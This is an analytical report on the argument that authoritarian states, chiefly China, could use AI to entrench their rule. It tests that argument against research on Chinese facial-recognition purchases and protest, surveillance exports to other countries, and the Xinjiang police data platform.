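# The AI race with China and the claim that authoritarian states could use advanced technology to entrench their rule

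## The argument and its steps

Many Western officials, technology executives and analysts argue that artificial intelligence (AI), along with biotechnology and robotics, could help authoritarian governments strengthen their hold on power and spread their methods of rule to other countries. They nearly always have China in mind, and usually conclude that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of it in these technologies. The argument took shape between 2017 and 2021, and politicians and companies now use it in debates over chip exports, alliances and AI regulation.

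### Terms

In an authoritarian state, rulers face little organised political competition, and no court, parliament or electorate can stop them. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research institute that rates the world's governments, sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, according to UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026). Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that the opposition has no fair chance of winning, while closed autocracies, such as China, hold no multiparty elections for their top offices. The institute's latest count, reported in WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026), is 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74% of the world's people living under autocratic rule. The share was 50% in 2005, according to the institute's *Democracy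 Report 2026* (2026).

Countries also move between these classes. The V-Dem Institute puts American democracy back at its 1965 level, and WEXFO lists Britain among ten countries that have newly begun to slide towards autocracy. A country can move towards autocracy and still be a democracy, but anyone who wants the democracies to win is assuming that they will remain democracies.

Entrenchment means a lasting drop in the chance that anyone can remove a government or make it change. This is a stricter standard than effective policing, because a police force might use new cameras to catch twice as many dissidents without making the government any less likely to fall.

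Techno-authoritarianism is rule without free elections or independent courts that relies on digital technology to watch, sort and control people. Polyakova and Meserole (2019), in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, similarly use "digital authoritarianism" to mean authoritarian regimes' use of information technology at home and abroad. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, prefer a wider definition that includes authoritarian practices under any kind of government, and they study American and British police systems alongside Chinese and Russian ones. The narrower definition excludes anything a democracy does. Feldstein (2022), in *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, found AI surveillance technology in 97 countries, 52 of which were democracies, so having the technology does not show that a government is authoritarian.

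Great-power competition is rivalry between the strongest states, here mainly the United States and China, for military, economic and political advantage. The National Interest's *The Paradox of Technological Great Power Competition* adds that the two are also competing over the character of the world order and the values behind it.

Race framing goes further and describes AI development as a contest between states that one side will win and the other lose. President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a clear example, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes it as typical of the American mood. A race needs a finish line, whereas two countries can compete in car-making for a century without either winning. It also needs at least two competitors who are trying to reach that line, as a critic quoted in *The three main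 doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out.

### The six steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The technology makes control of a population cheaper or more effective.
2. Authoritarian states will use it for that purpose.
3. They will spread it to other countries.
4. Whoever leads in the technology decides which political model prevails.
5. Democracies can keep the lead by moving faster together.
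6. So democracies should align their policies, loosen regulation and restrict their rivals.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims of fact. The reasoning behind step 1 is mostly about money. Robert Kagan (2019), an American writer on foreign policy, argued in *The Strongmen Strike Back* that many past dictatorships were lenient with their people because they could not afford to be harsher. East Germany had the skill and resources to watch its population closely, but most autocracies did not. Kagan argued that an autocrat with AI no longer depends on expensive armies and police. Sania and colleagues also see the change as one of cost. States spied on their citizens long before AI, but software now does work that once needed a large staff.

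Claims like these can be tested, but not easily. Weiss (2020), in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, named two problems. The first is selection, because governments that buy surveillance systems may differ from those that decline them, and may already have been growing harsher. The second is that a government without the cameras might have become just as repressive by relying on informers and beatings. A country with many cameras and few protests therefore proves little by itself. Weiss also doubted step 3 as people usually state it. She wrote that China subsidises and sells the equipment, but that this is different from a campaign to remake other countries in its image, and that how buyers use it depends more on local politics than on Chinese strategy.

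Steps 4 and 5 are claims about strategy, so evidence on Chinese policing cannot settle them. Step 4 has a mild version and a strong one. In the mild version, leading countries write the technical standards, win the export markets and gain prestige for their political system. Brookings, the Washington think tank, argues along these lines that the prestige and reach of liberal values are at stake. The strong version concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers expect the first state that builds it to be able to take over the world. The two versions call for quite different policies, because a lead of a few months in the best AI model hardly matters if influence builds up slowly through standards and sales, but could be all that matters if one breakthrough decides the outcome.

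Step 4 looks like the weakest part of the argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in one model would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Step 5 has a related gap. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, a government trying to keep the lead has no point at which it can stop.

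Step 6 is a policy conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the first three steps. Polyakova and Meserole, for example, accept that digital tools strengthen autocrats, that China and Russia use them, and that both countries export them. They count at least 18 countries with Chinese surveillance and monitoring systems. They recommend tighter export controls on technology that advances digital authoritarianism, sanctions on the regimes and their suppliers, a code of conduct for democracies, and public education about manipulation. A government could do all of this without loosening any rules on its own AI companies.

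Someone can accept the first five steps and still reject the sixth, because the premise that democracies must lead can support either slowing down or speeding up. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to improve safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Amodei, whom Qian quotes, wants the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and spare American developers European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the bargain behind such statements a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which the public accepts privacy and security risks now in exchange for a lasting advantage, and the leader writes the rules later.

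### Where the argument came from

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English within two weeks. Under the plan, China's AI was to be in step with the world's advanced levels by 2020, and some of its AI technologies were to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing".

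Western readers could find support for three of the six steps in the plan. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and said China must seize the initiative, which sounds like a rival's version of step 4. It also wrote that AI could track "group cognition and psychological changes" and would play an irreplaceable role in keeping society stable, which is close to an official endorsement of steps 1 and 2. Both readings need care, because the sentence on stability ends a paragraph about ageing, medical care, pensions and pollution, and the State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips and promised rules on ethics and safety. A separate dispute is whether Chinese policy aims to win the race that Americans describe.

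The debate on technology and autocracy grew quickly in early 2019. In January the political scientist Larry Diamond warned of a "postmodern totalitarianism" in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) and pointed to China's surveillance projects. In March Richard Fontaine and Kara Frederick of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *The Autocrat's New Tool Kit* (2019) in the Wall Street Journal. They predicted that new tools would strengthen autocrats' "internal grip" and that "even second-tier tyrannies" would soon be able to buy them. The Washington Post published Kagan's essay within days of theirs.

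These writers relied mainly on examples and forecasts. Fontaine and Frederick cited the analysis of data on Muslims in Xinjiang, about 5,000 facial-recognition cameras in Moscow, and a planned Egyptian capital with sensors everywhere. The examples show that governments wanted the tools, and in Xinjiang used them harshly, but not how much longer a government with the tools can expect to last. Not everybody accepted the division into two camps. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told Axios, for *A paradise for the age of the techno-autocrat*, that it was "ahistorical" to expect Western governments not to use such powerful tools.

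In October 2020 Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine argued in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* that autocracies had caught up while the democracies drifted apart. They proposed an alliance of twelve "techno-democracies", the T-12, to coordinate technology policy. In *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise*, Feldstein wrote that a similar proposal, the "Technology 10", was gaining support after Joe Biden's election that November. CSIS's *Toward a T12* records that the new administration then made technology cooperation with allies central to its emerging China strategy.

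The Observer Research Foundation's *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies*, from October 2021, is the fullest short statement of the idea. Members would need large economies, broad technological strength and a commitment to liberal democracy, and they would work together on research, supply chains, technical standards and export controls. The essay answers the worry that the United States would dominate by arguing that every member controls something the others need. It answers the worry about a "Tech Cold War" by arguing that the split with China has already begun, and that China would have little reason to build a separate technological sphere against countries with most of the world's output and research spending. This second reply is the strongest form of step 5, but it works only if the members act as a bloc, and the essay concedes that European leaders had been calling for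 their own technological sovereignty.

The most influential American version came from a public body. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in the chair, and it published its *Final Report* in March 2021. The commissioners wrote that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake it in AI within a decade. They also held that advances in AI build on themselves and favour whoever moves first, which is their ground for step 4. They asked the government to do the following, among much else:

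- double non-defence spending on AI research every year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026;
- stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips;
- coordinate export controls on chip-making equipment with allies;
- lead an international Emerging Technology Coalition;
- secure American leadership in a list of further technologies that included biotechnology and robotics.

The executive summary leaves out one part of step 6, the call to loosen regulation of AI companies. The commissioners wanted public money, skilled immigrants and a White House strategy, and in *Upholding Democratic Values*, their chapter on civil liberties, they asked for stronger oversight of the government's own use of AI. In 2021, then, they could argue at length for winning the competition with China without arguing for deregulation. Four years later, Cruz put deregulation at the centre of his version.

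### The argument now

*China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), an expert comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, shows how the argument has changed. It begins with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control stifles innovation and growth, while one who loosens control risks being overthrown. The idea had long been reassuring because, if it held, democracies would keep their technological lead without much effort.

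The comment argues that China's leaders escaped it by combining firm political control with selective openness. They paid for education and research, let scientists travel, and tolerated private firms and media under party supervision. They also moved from mass violence to selective, pre-emptive repression, and the party now keeps control increasingly "through algorithms rather than force". China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025. The comment concludes that the United States, Europe and Japan must coordinate their defence and technology policies and protect their research budgets.

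The evidence for Chinese innovation is fairly solid, and it makes step 5 harder than it looked in 2019, because democracies can no longer count on autocracy to hold China back. Steps 1 and 2 depend on the sentence about algorithms, which no measurement supports. Neither the comment nor the 2021 Commission calls for deregulation.

This report tests the steps against nine cases. Four concern what the technology does or could do for a regime, two concern how the argument is used in London and Washington, and three concern objections.

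| Case | Steps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in China and its sale abroad | 1, 2, 3 | Do the cameras reduce protest, and what happens in the countries that buy them? |
| Chinese police databases, DNA collection and robots | 1, 2 | Does the claim hold for biotechnology and robotics as well as AI? |
| Chinese language models | 1 | Does censored AI help a ruler, or leave the ruler badly informed? |
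| Permanent dictatorship through advanced AI | 1, 4 | Could cheaper control become control that nobody can break? |
| Britain's technology pact with the United States | 5, 6 | What do allies agree to when they align? |
| The China race as an argument in Washington | 6 | Who uses the argument, and for which policies? |
| The aims of China's AI policy | 4, 5 | Is China running the race that Americans describe? |
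| An American Manhattan Project for AI | 4, 5 | Would a sprint secure the lead, and how would China respond? |
| The same tools in the United States and Britain | 2, 4 | Does a democratic lead protect people from these uses? |

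## Facial recognition and protest in China, and its sale abroad

China's Ministry of Finance keeps a database of purchases by government bodies, including police forces, and news reports record at least some of the protests those forces face. Researchers can use these sources to study how surveillance technology and protest affect each other. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt, and it is still the best quantitative evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government control its population.

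"AI-tocracy" tests the claims that facial recognition helps police hold down unrest and that police spending on it makes China's AI firms more innovative. If both are true, repression and innovation reinforce each other, and Huntington's dilemma, in which a ruler must choose between control and growth, is much weaker.

### The data

The economists measured unrest with GDELT, an automated project that collects news reports from around the world and codes the events in them. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, divided into protests, demands (such as for material aid or a change of leader) and threats (such as to boycott). Judging by the paper's averages, only about a quarter of the events were protests.

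To measure police purchases of the technology, the researchers matched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and police forces or other public security bodies. In August 2018, for example, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

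The economists measured innovation by counting the new programs and major upgrades that Chinese firms have to register with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They trained a neural network to sort the entries into software for governments, software for commercial customers and general software. It picked the right category about 72% of the time, so their totals are more reliable than their split between government and commercial software.

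### What police bought after unrest

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies. The economists compared each prefecture with itself over time, removed nationwide changes, and accounted for local income, population and government revenue. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters.

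Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the video the software needs. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. Kagan's argument that an autocrat with AI needs fewer people had previously rested on examples, and these hiring figures are some of the first systematic support for it.

A simple comparison over time could still mislead, because rapid growth might give a city both more protests and a bigger police budget. The economists therefore used the weather, which changes the amount of unrest by chance. They took 18 daily measurements, such as rain, thunder, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Police bought more AI after the unrest that the weather could account for, and the effect, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations,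 was larger than in the simple comparison.

"Conducive" weather here means any weather associated with more unrest. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford brief on an earlier version of the study, gives the example of good weather, which makes it easier to gather in the street. But extreme weather can also cause hardship and anger at officials, and weather affects how easily police can move around.

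This part of the design has a weakness, which Beraja and colleagues disclose in a footnote. Weather alone did not predict local unrest well. It did so only in combination with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, so thunder in one city matters mostly when people in other cities are already protesting. Those may be politically tense days, when police also behave differently. But such tension should affect most prefectures at once, and comparing prefectures within the same quarter removes much of its effect. Weather is still a reasonable source of chance variation, though less reliable than a lottery.

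### Whether police AI holds unrest down

The effect of the technology on protest is harder to measure. Police buy AI where people protest, so the places with the most AI would tend to have the most unrest even if the technology reduced it. MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* quotes the economists as saying they "cannot directly estimate the effect", and they used an indirect method instead.

Suppose two prefectures have the same protest-friendly weather in the same quarter, but one already owns much more police AI. If the AI works, the weather should produce less unrest there. As an equation:

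*unrest = a × (police AI already owned) + b × (conducive weather) + c × (weather × police AI already owned) + controls*

The key number is *c*. If it is negative, unrest responds less to the weather where police own more AI. The economists then replaced police AI with other variables to see whether those variables had the same effect. All figures below are in standard deviations and come from the versions of the analysis with the fewest controls.

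| What the prefecture has more of | Effect of conducive weather on unrest (*b*) | Change in that effect per standard deviation more (*c*) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 | −0.23 | 25% |
| Police AI together with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 | 62% |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 | 5%, not significant |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 | 1%, not significant |

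Police AI cut the effect of the weather on protests by a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras without AI did not reduce it.

The third row is a placebo test using AI that hospitals, schools and public banks buy from the same firms. If prefectures with a lot of police AI were calmer only because they had competent, modern-minded officials, prefectures with more AI in hospitals should have been calmer too, but they were not. The fourth row addresses the concern that earlier protests, and any crackdown that followed, had changed how people react. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the main result either.

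The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect of police AI is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual thresholds, though it is significant at the 5% level once the economists allow for population. The margins of error for the police and placebo estimates also overlap, so the placebo test supports the police explanation but does not prove that the two kinds of AI differ in their effects.

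The one-quarter reduction is in how strongly unrest reacts to conducive weather, not in the number of protests. In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI had 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or roughly 0.15 fewer events every three months against an average of 2.4. With all the controls included, the difference shrinks further and is no longer significant. For AI combined with cameras, the association with unrest is positive, probably because police buy both where unrest is already common. The economists found that police AI dampens flare-ups, but not that it makes a place much quieter overall.

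### From police contracts to better software

The second half of the study examines the firms. The economists counted a contract as politically motivated if a police or security body awarded it in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They inferred the motive from the timing because no contract states it.

Two years after winning its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10.7 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Around five of these were commercial and three or four were for governments. Firms that won contracts had not been growing faster than others beforehand.

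The economists also tested whether any government contract would have helped as much, using firms whose first contract came from a non-police body, such as a hospital or bank, in a prefecture with as much unrest. Firms with police contracts still pulled ahead by 4 to 10 products, depending on the method. The advantage is not statistically significant in one of the six versions of the test, which also held firm size and contract value constant. The economists argue that these controls remove part of the effect they want to measure, because money is one way a contract helps.

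Firms with a politically motivated contract also became 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with a non-police contract. Beraja and colleagues describe this as a tripling, but it starts from a low base. They identified only 176 export deals among the 7,837 firms.

When people protest, the local police respond by ordering facial recognition. The firm that wins the order gets money and, more unusually, data. Facial-recognition software improves as it processes more faces, and police have enormous collections of street video and identity records. The firm can also use what it learns in products for shops and offices, so its commercial business grows too. The next police force that faces unrest can then buy a better system than the last one did.

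This feedback loop matters more to the argument about entrenchment than the size of any single effect. Repression has often slowed growth in dictatorships, because fear and confiscation discourage investment. In this case, spending on repression also funds research. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that the paper was "excellent and important" and pointed to the same loop.

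But nobody has observed the whole loop. The economists measured its parts separately: unrest leads to purchases, purchases dampen unrest, and contracts lead to more software. They did not test whether the newer software suppresses protest any better than the older software. If it doesn't, the loop could run for years without making the government any safer. They also studied only facial-recognition firms, so they could not tell whether police money drew engineers away from other kinds of AI.

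### What calmer streets say about the regime

Both halves of the study depend on news reports of unrest in a country that censors the news, so their counts can be misleading. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), which the American advocacy group compiles from news, civil society groups and Chinese social media, lists 846 protests and other acts of dissent in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the drop to censorship. On 12 February China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings", and protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by an estimated 50%. In the third quarter the monitor counted 948 events, 33% fewer than a year earlier, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

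Even a good count misses most protests. The Monitor's staff estimate that China has about 100,000 collective protests a year, most of which never become known outside the country, according to 聯合新聞網's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026). If the true number was similar in the 2010s, GDELT's 9,267 events, or about 1,300 a year, mean the study covers roughly 1% of protests.

Missing events do no harm if they are missing at random, but a prefecture that buys police AI may also get better at keeping protests out of the news. The economists would then have found the same pattern even if the protests themselves had not changed. Deletions are not random, since Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from June to December 2025 and found that two-thirds had disappeared, with the highest rates for posts about Beijing and Xinjiang and for those showing police detaining or attacking people.

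Beraja and colleagues gave three answers to the concern that censorship explains their result. Earlier research had found that censors mostly left local unrest alone, their counts were close to those of Radio Free Asia, and their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors would presumably treat differently. The first answer would be hard to defend for 2026, but the study ends in 2020. For that period, the three together make it unlikely that censorship explains the whole result, though it may explain some of it.

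There is a larger gap between reducing local protest and entrenching the regime, because most Chinese protesters aren't trying to remove their government. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36% of the events that Freedom House recorded, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. The homeowners complained mainly about management fees and the misuse of maintenance funds. Some political scientists think that news of local unrest helps Beijing, because the leadership learns from it which local officials are failing. A drop in protests over unpaid wages could make the party safer or just leave it less well informed.

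A crackdown does not always keep a protest small. In June 2026 residents of Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man who had abused and killed adopted cats and dogs. Police detained some of the protesters on the first day, which brought more people out, and the protest lasted four days before the authorities broke it up. Freedom House has counted at least 30 protests since 2024 in which harm to a person or an animal brought hundreds onto the streets, often within hours. Facial recognition helps most against people whom police already have a reason to watch, and police probably had no reason to watch most of the Chongqing protesters beforehand.

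The number of protests has also grown as the technology spread. Tibetan Review, relaying an analysis for Sky News, reported 48% more protests in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The rise shows that police AI has not come close to ending protests, but it doesn't refute the study. China has had a long property slump and many unpaid workers, and there might have been still more protests without the cameras.

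The contract data end in 2019, before large language models and much of today's video analysis, so the study may understate what police can do now. It may also overstate the effect of later systems, because a city's first facial-recognition system probably changes more than its tenth, and protesters learn to cover their faces. The economists have made their data public, but nobody seems to have published a replication or an update yet.

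In the abstract they wrote that AI innovation "entrenches the regime", but they were more cautious in a footnote, where they wrote that they do not take their findings to mean that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, adding "(yet)". They claim only that AI supplies "a component of China's coercive capacity". The footnote fits the evidence better. Chinese police do buy AI to control unrest, which is good support for step 2 of the argument, and the AI probably helps them with local flare-ups, which supports a modest version of step 1. The study doesn't show whether AI will keep the Communist Party in power longer, because it covers seven years in which the party never came near to losing power.

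### Which countries buy from China

A study of China alone cannot include governments that fall, so the same four economists next looked at other countries. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built a list of international deals in facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. They started from the sources behind Feldstein's 2019 survey of AI surveillance, searched the websites and press coverage of the firms in it, and added firms from a financial database. People then checked every deal that software had flagged. The final list has 1,636 deals, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

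China has made the most deals to export facial recognition, with 250, followed by the United States with 215, a smaller gap than the political debate would suggest. But China has sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, compared with 57 for the United States.

China exports a lot of everything, so the economists compared its exports of surveillance AI with those of other advanced goods, such as robots and genomic products. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they estimated that China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to sell surveillance AI to a given country, beyond any general advantage in advanced technology. This was by far the largest such advantage of any exporter. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the data on AI deals come from company announcements and the other figures from trade statistics. American firms might also avoid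 announcing sales to dictators, but the economists got much the same result when they left the United States out.

They also found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, relative to its pattern for other advanced goods. China showed no such tilt in any other advanced technology, and neither did American exporters of surveillance AI. Three American firms, IBM, Microsoft and Google, have published policies that restrict such sales, but the Chinese tilt existed in a weaker form before the first of these policies in 2018.

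Even so, autocracies and weak democracies in the sample made about three-quarters of their deals with sellers outside China. On average, each made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones. Mature democracies, which are generally richer, averaged 18.2 deals.

The timing of purchases is the best clue to what the buyers wanted. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when their unrest was one standard deviation higher. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese goods.

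The economists think that unrest causes the purchases. That is plausible and matches what Chinese police did at home, but the data are weaker here. They are yearly, so they cannot show whether the unrest or the contract came first within a year. "Unrest" is also much broader than in the Chinese study. It covers 18.4 million events worldwide and includes sanctions, investigations and statements of disapproval, so a year of high unrest might only have had more political disputes than usual.

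Countries that bought more Chinese AI in years of unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the AI caused this. They think that rulers who were consolidating power both bought the AI and undermined elections, and two of their other findings are consistent with this explanation. The same rulers bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, and elections also deteriorated in countries that bought American surveillance AI, though that estimate is less precise.

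One comparison in the study comes close to measuring entrenchment. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI than most during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The economists point out that the sample is small. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. Rulers who buy surveillance equipment in a crisis are also probably more determined to stay in power than those who don't, whatever the equipment does. Weiss described this selection problem in 2020, and it remains after five years of better data.

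### Surveillance sold by the city

Much of this trade consists of "safe city" or "smart city" projects. According to the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, a typical package has thousands of cameras with software that recognises faces and number plates, and Chinese packages often include a control room from which police can follow people through the city in real time. Ghana is installing such cameras in Accra, its regional capitals and at its points of entry, using facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei.

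The number of countries that buy Chinese surveillance technology depends on which technology is counted. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* lists estimates of over 100 countries for smart-city technology of any kind, 47 to 65 for AI surveillance components, and at least 80 for platforms that combine data from different sources. Governments can use the same cameras to find stolen cars or an opposition leader, and the review warns that none of these estimates shows how they use the technology. People who quote the numbers tend to leave out that warning.

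In March 2026 IDS published a study of 11 African countries, which had together spent at least $2 billion on Chinese surveillance systems, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nyabiage reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies had supplied all 11 and that Chinese banks were increasingly lending the money. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study, told the civil-society alliance CIVICUS in an interview, *AI*, that African governments use the systems to monitor dissent and consolidate state control.

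These findings confirm that the equipment has spread and that some governments use it against opponents, but they do not measure how much dissent it prevents. Beraja and colleagues estimated that effect for Chinese prefectures, but nobody has yet done so for Nairobi or Lusaka.

### Whether buyers or China drive the trade

Some researchers dispute the view that China is spreading its political model and think the buyers matter more. Bulelani Jili, who studies Chinese technology in Africa, starts with the buyers' plans. In *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, Jili (2022) links Kenya's safe-city system to a national broadband strategy that the Kenyan government announced in 2018 and hired Huawei to help carry out. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei's surveillance tools and observes that planners see smart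 cities as a way to solve ordinary development problems.

The trade figures mostly support this view. Countries turn to China when they face unrest at home, which suggests that their own demand drives the purchases. Countries that receive more Chinese aid are no more likely to buy surveillance AI, which is evidence against the idea that Beijing uses aid to push it on them. Chinese investment in infrastructure also does not rise in years of unrest, so the purchases are not part of a general increase in Chinese activity.

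China still does a good deal to support the sales. Its officials have promoted a "Digital Silk Road" since 2015, its banks lend for the projects, and Huawei runs a financing programme for smart cities, as CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* describes. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing quietly subsidises sales to autocracies. Cheap credit matters most to governments that could not otherwise afford the equipment. By the cost argument, these same governments would once have been too poor to watch their people closely.

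The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Chinese police, worried about protests at home, paid for an industry that became good at surveillance and began to export. Foreign rulers worried about protests in their own countries then bought its products. A Chinese government that wanted only trade, with no plan to remake other countries, would have got much the same result. Step 3 of the argument therefore holds if it means that surveillance tools spread, but it is much weaker if it means that China is exporting its system of government.

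Pressure on Beijing might stop the sales if it were pushing the equipment on reluctant governments, but if the buyers want it, they can look elsewhere, and most of their deals already go to sellers outside China. A lead in frontier AI would not change much here, because these sales took place between 2008 and 2021 and depended on cameras, cheap credit and a willing police force. The effects of a sale seem to depend largely on the buyer's existing courts, parliaments and elections. The economists found no decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during periods of unrest.

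## Police databases, DNA collection and robots in China

The protest study covered only facial recognition, across China as a whole. In Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, the authorities used a single police system from late 2016, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to combine data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. Over the next few years they held up to a million people in camps. This is one of the best-documented cases of a state using data to choose people for detention, because a police app, secret bulletins, a list of detainees and a supplier's emails all leaked. Most of the record ends in 2019, so it describes older technology.

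### How the Xinjiang platform worked

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The group obtained the app that officers had on their phones and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it.

Cameras, checkpoints and devices that log nearby phones and computers recorded where people went, and the platform also drew on records of parcel deliveries and electricity use. Officials collected the rest of the data in person, using an app with fields for height, blood type, car colour, bank account, political affiliation, religion and activities abroad. The system linked every entry to the person's national identity number.

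The platform then flagged behaviour its designers considered abnormal. At petrol stations, for example, a camera read the number plate and the driver had to swipe an identity card. If the card did not belong to the car's registered owner, an officer received an alert. The platform also flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, whose phones had dropped off the network, who had stayed abroad "too long", or whose relatives had just got a new phone number. The app singled out 36 types of person for attention and treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

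An officer received each alert as a task. The officer questioned the person or the family, often searched the phone, picked an explanation from a menu and recorded whether police should investigate further. For high electricity use, the choices included new appliances, renovation work and "no explanation". When a flagged person passed through a checkpoint, the app could prompt officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest on the spot. Officials then used the flags and other information to decide whom to send to a camp. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found no sign that courts or prosecutors took part, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve an arrest.

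It isn't clear how much of this was artificial intelligence. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor who reviewed leaked documents about the platform for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, described a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement with AI. But when Human Rights Watch examined the app's code, it found mostly rules of the form "if a, then b", such as the one about petrol and car owners. Its researchers never saw the central system, which may have done more. The rules on record required a great deal of data and a government willing to collect it, but no machine learning, so a Chinese lag in frontier AI would not have prevented them.

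### Detentions and errors

The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), one of the secret papers that ICIJ published, gives exact figures for the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures as suspicious that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", which meant the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. They put 2,096 under surveillance and were unable to detain 5,508 for the time being. China's embassy in London called the leaked papers "pure fabrication and fake news". Mulvenon, who specialises in authenticating such documents, told ICIJ that they matched every template for classified Chinese papers he had seen.

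The bulletin also reports problems with the data. Some people on the list had moved away, some had phones registered in other names, and some were dead and other people were using their documents. The committee responded by ordering more thorough searches. In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (2025), Dake Kang of the Associated Press (AP) describes further faults. Engineers at Landasoft, a Shanghai software supplier, rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people whom the software had rated high-risk could go free. A former police officer checked identity cards against camera matches and found that the cameras often identified the wrong person. Officers were nevertheless told that "computers cannot lie", and many were too afraid to question the lists.

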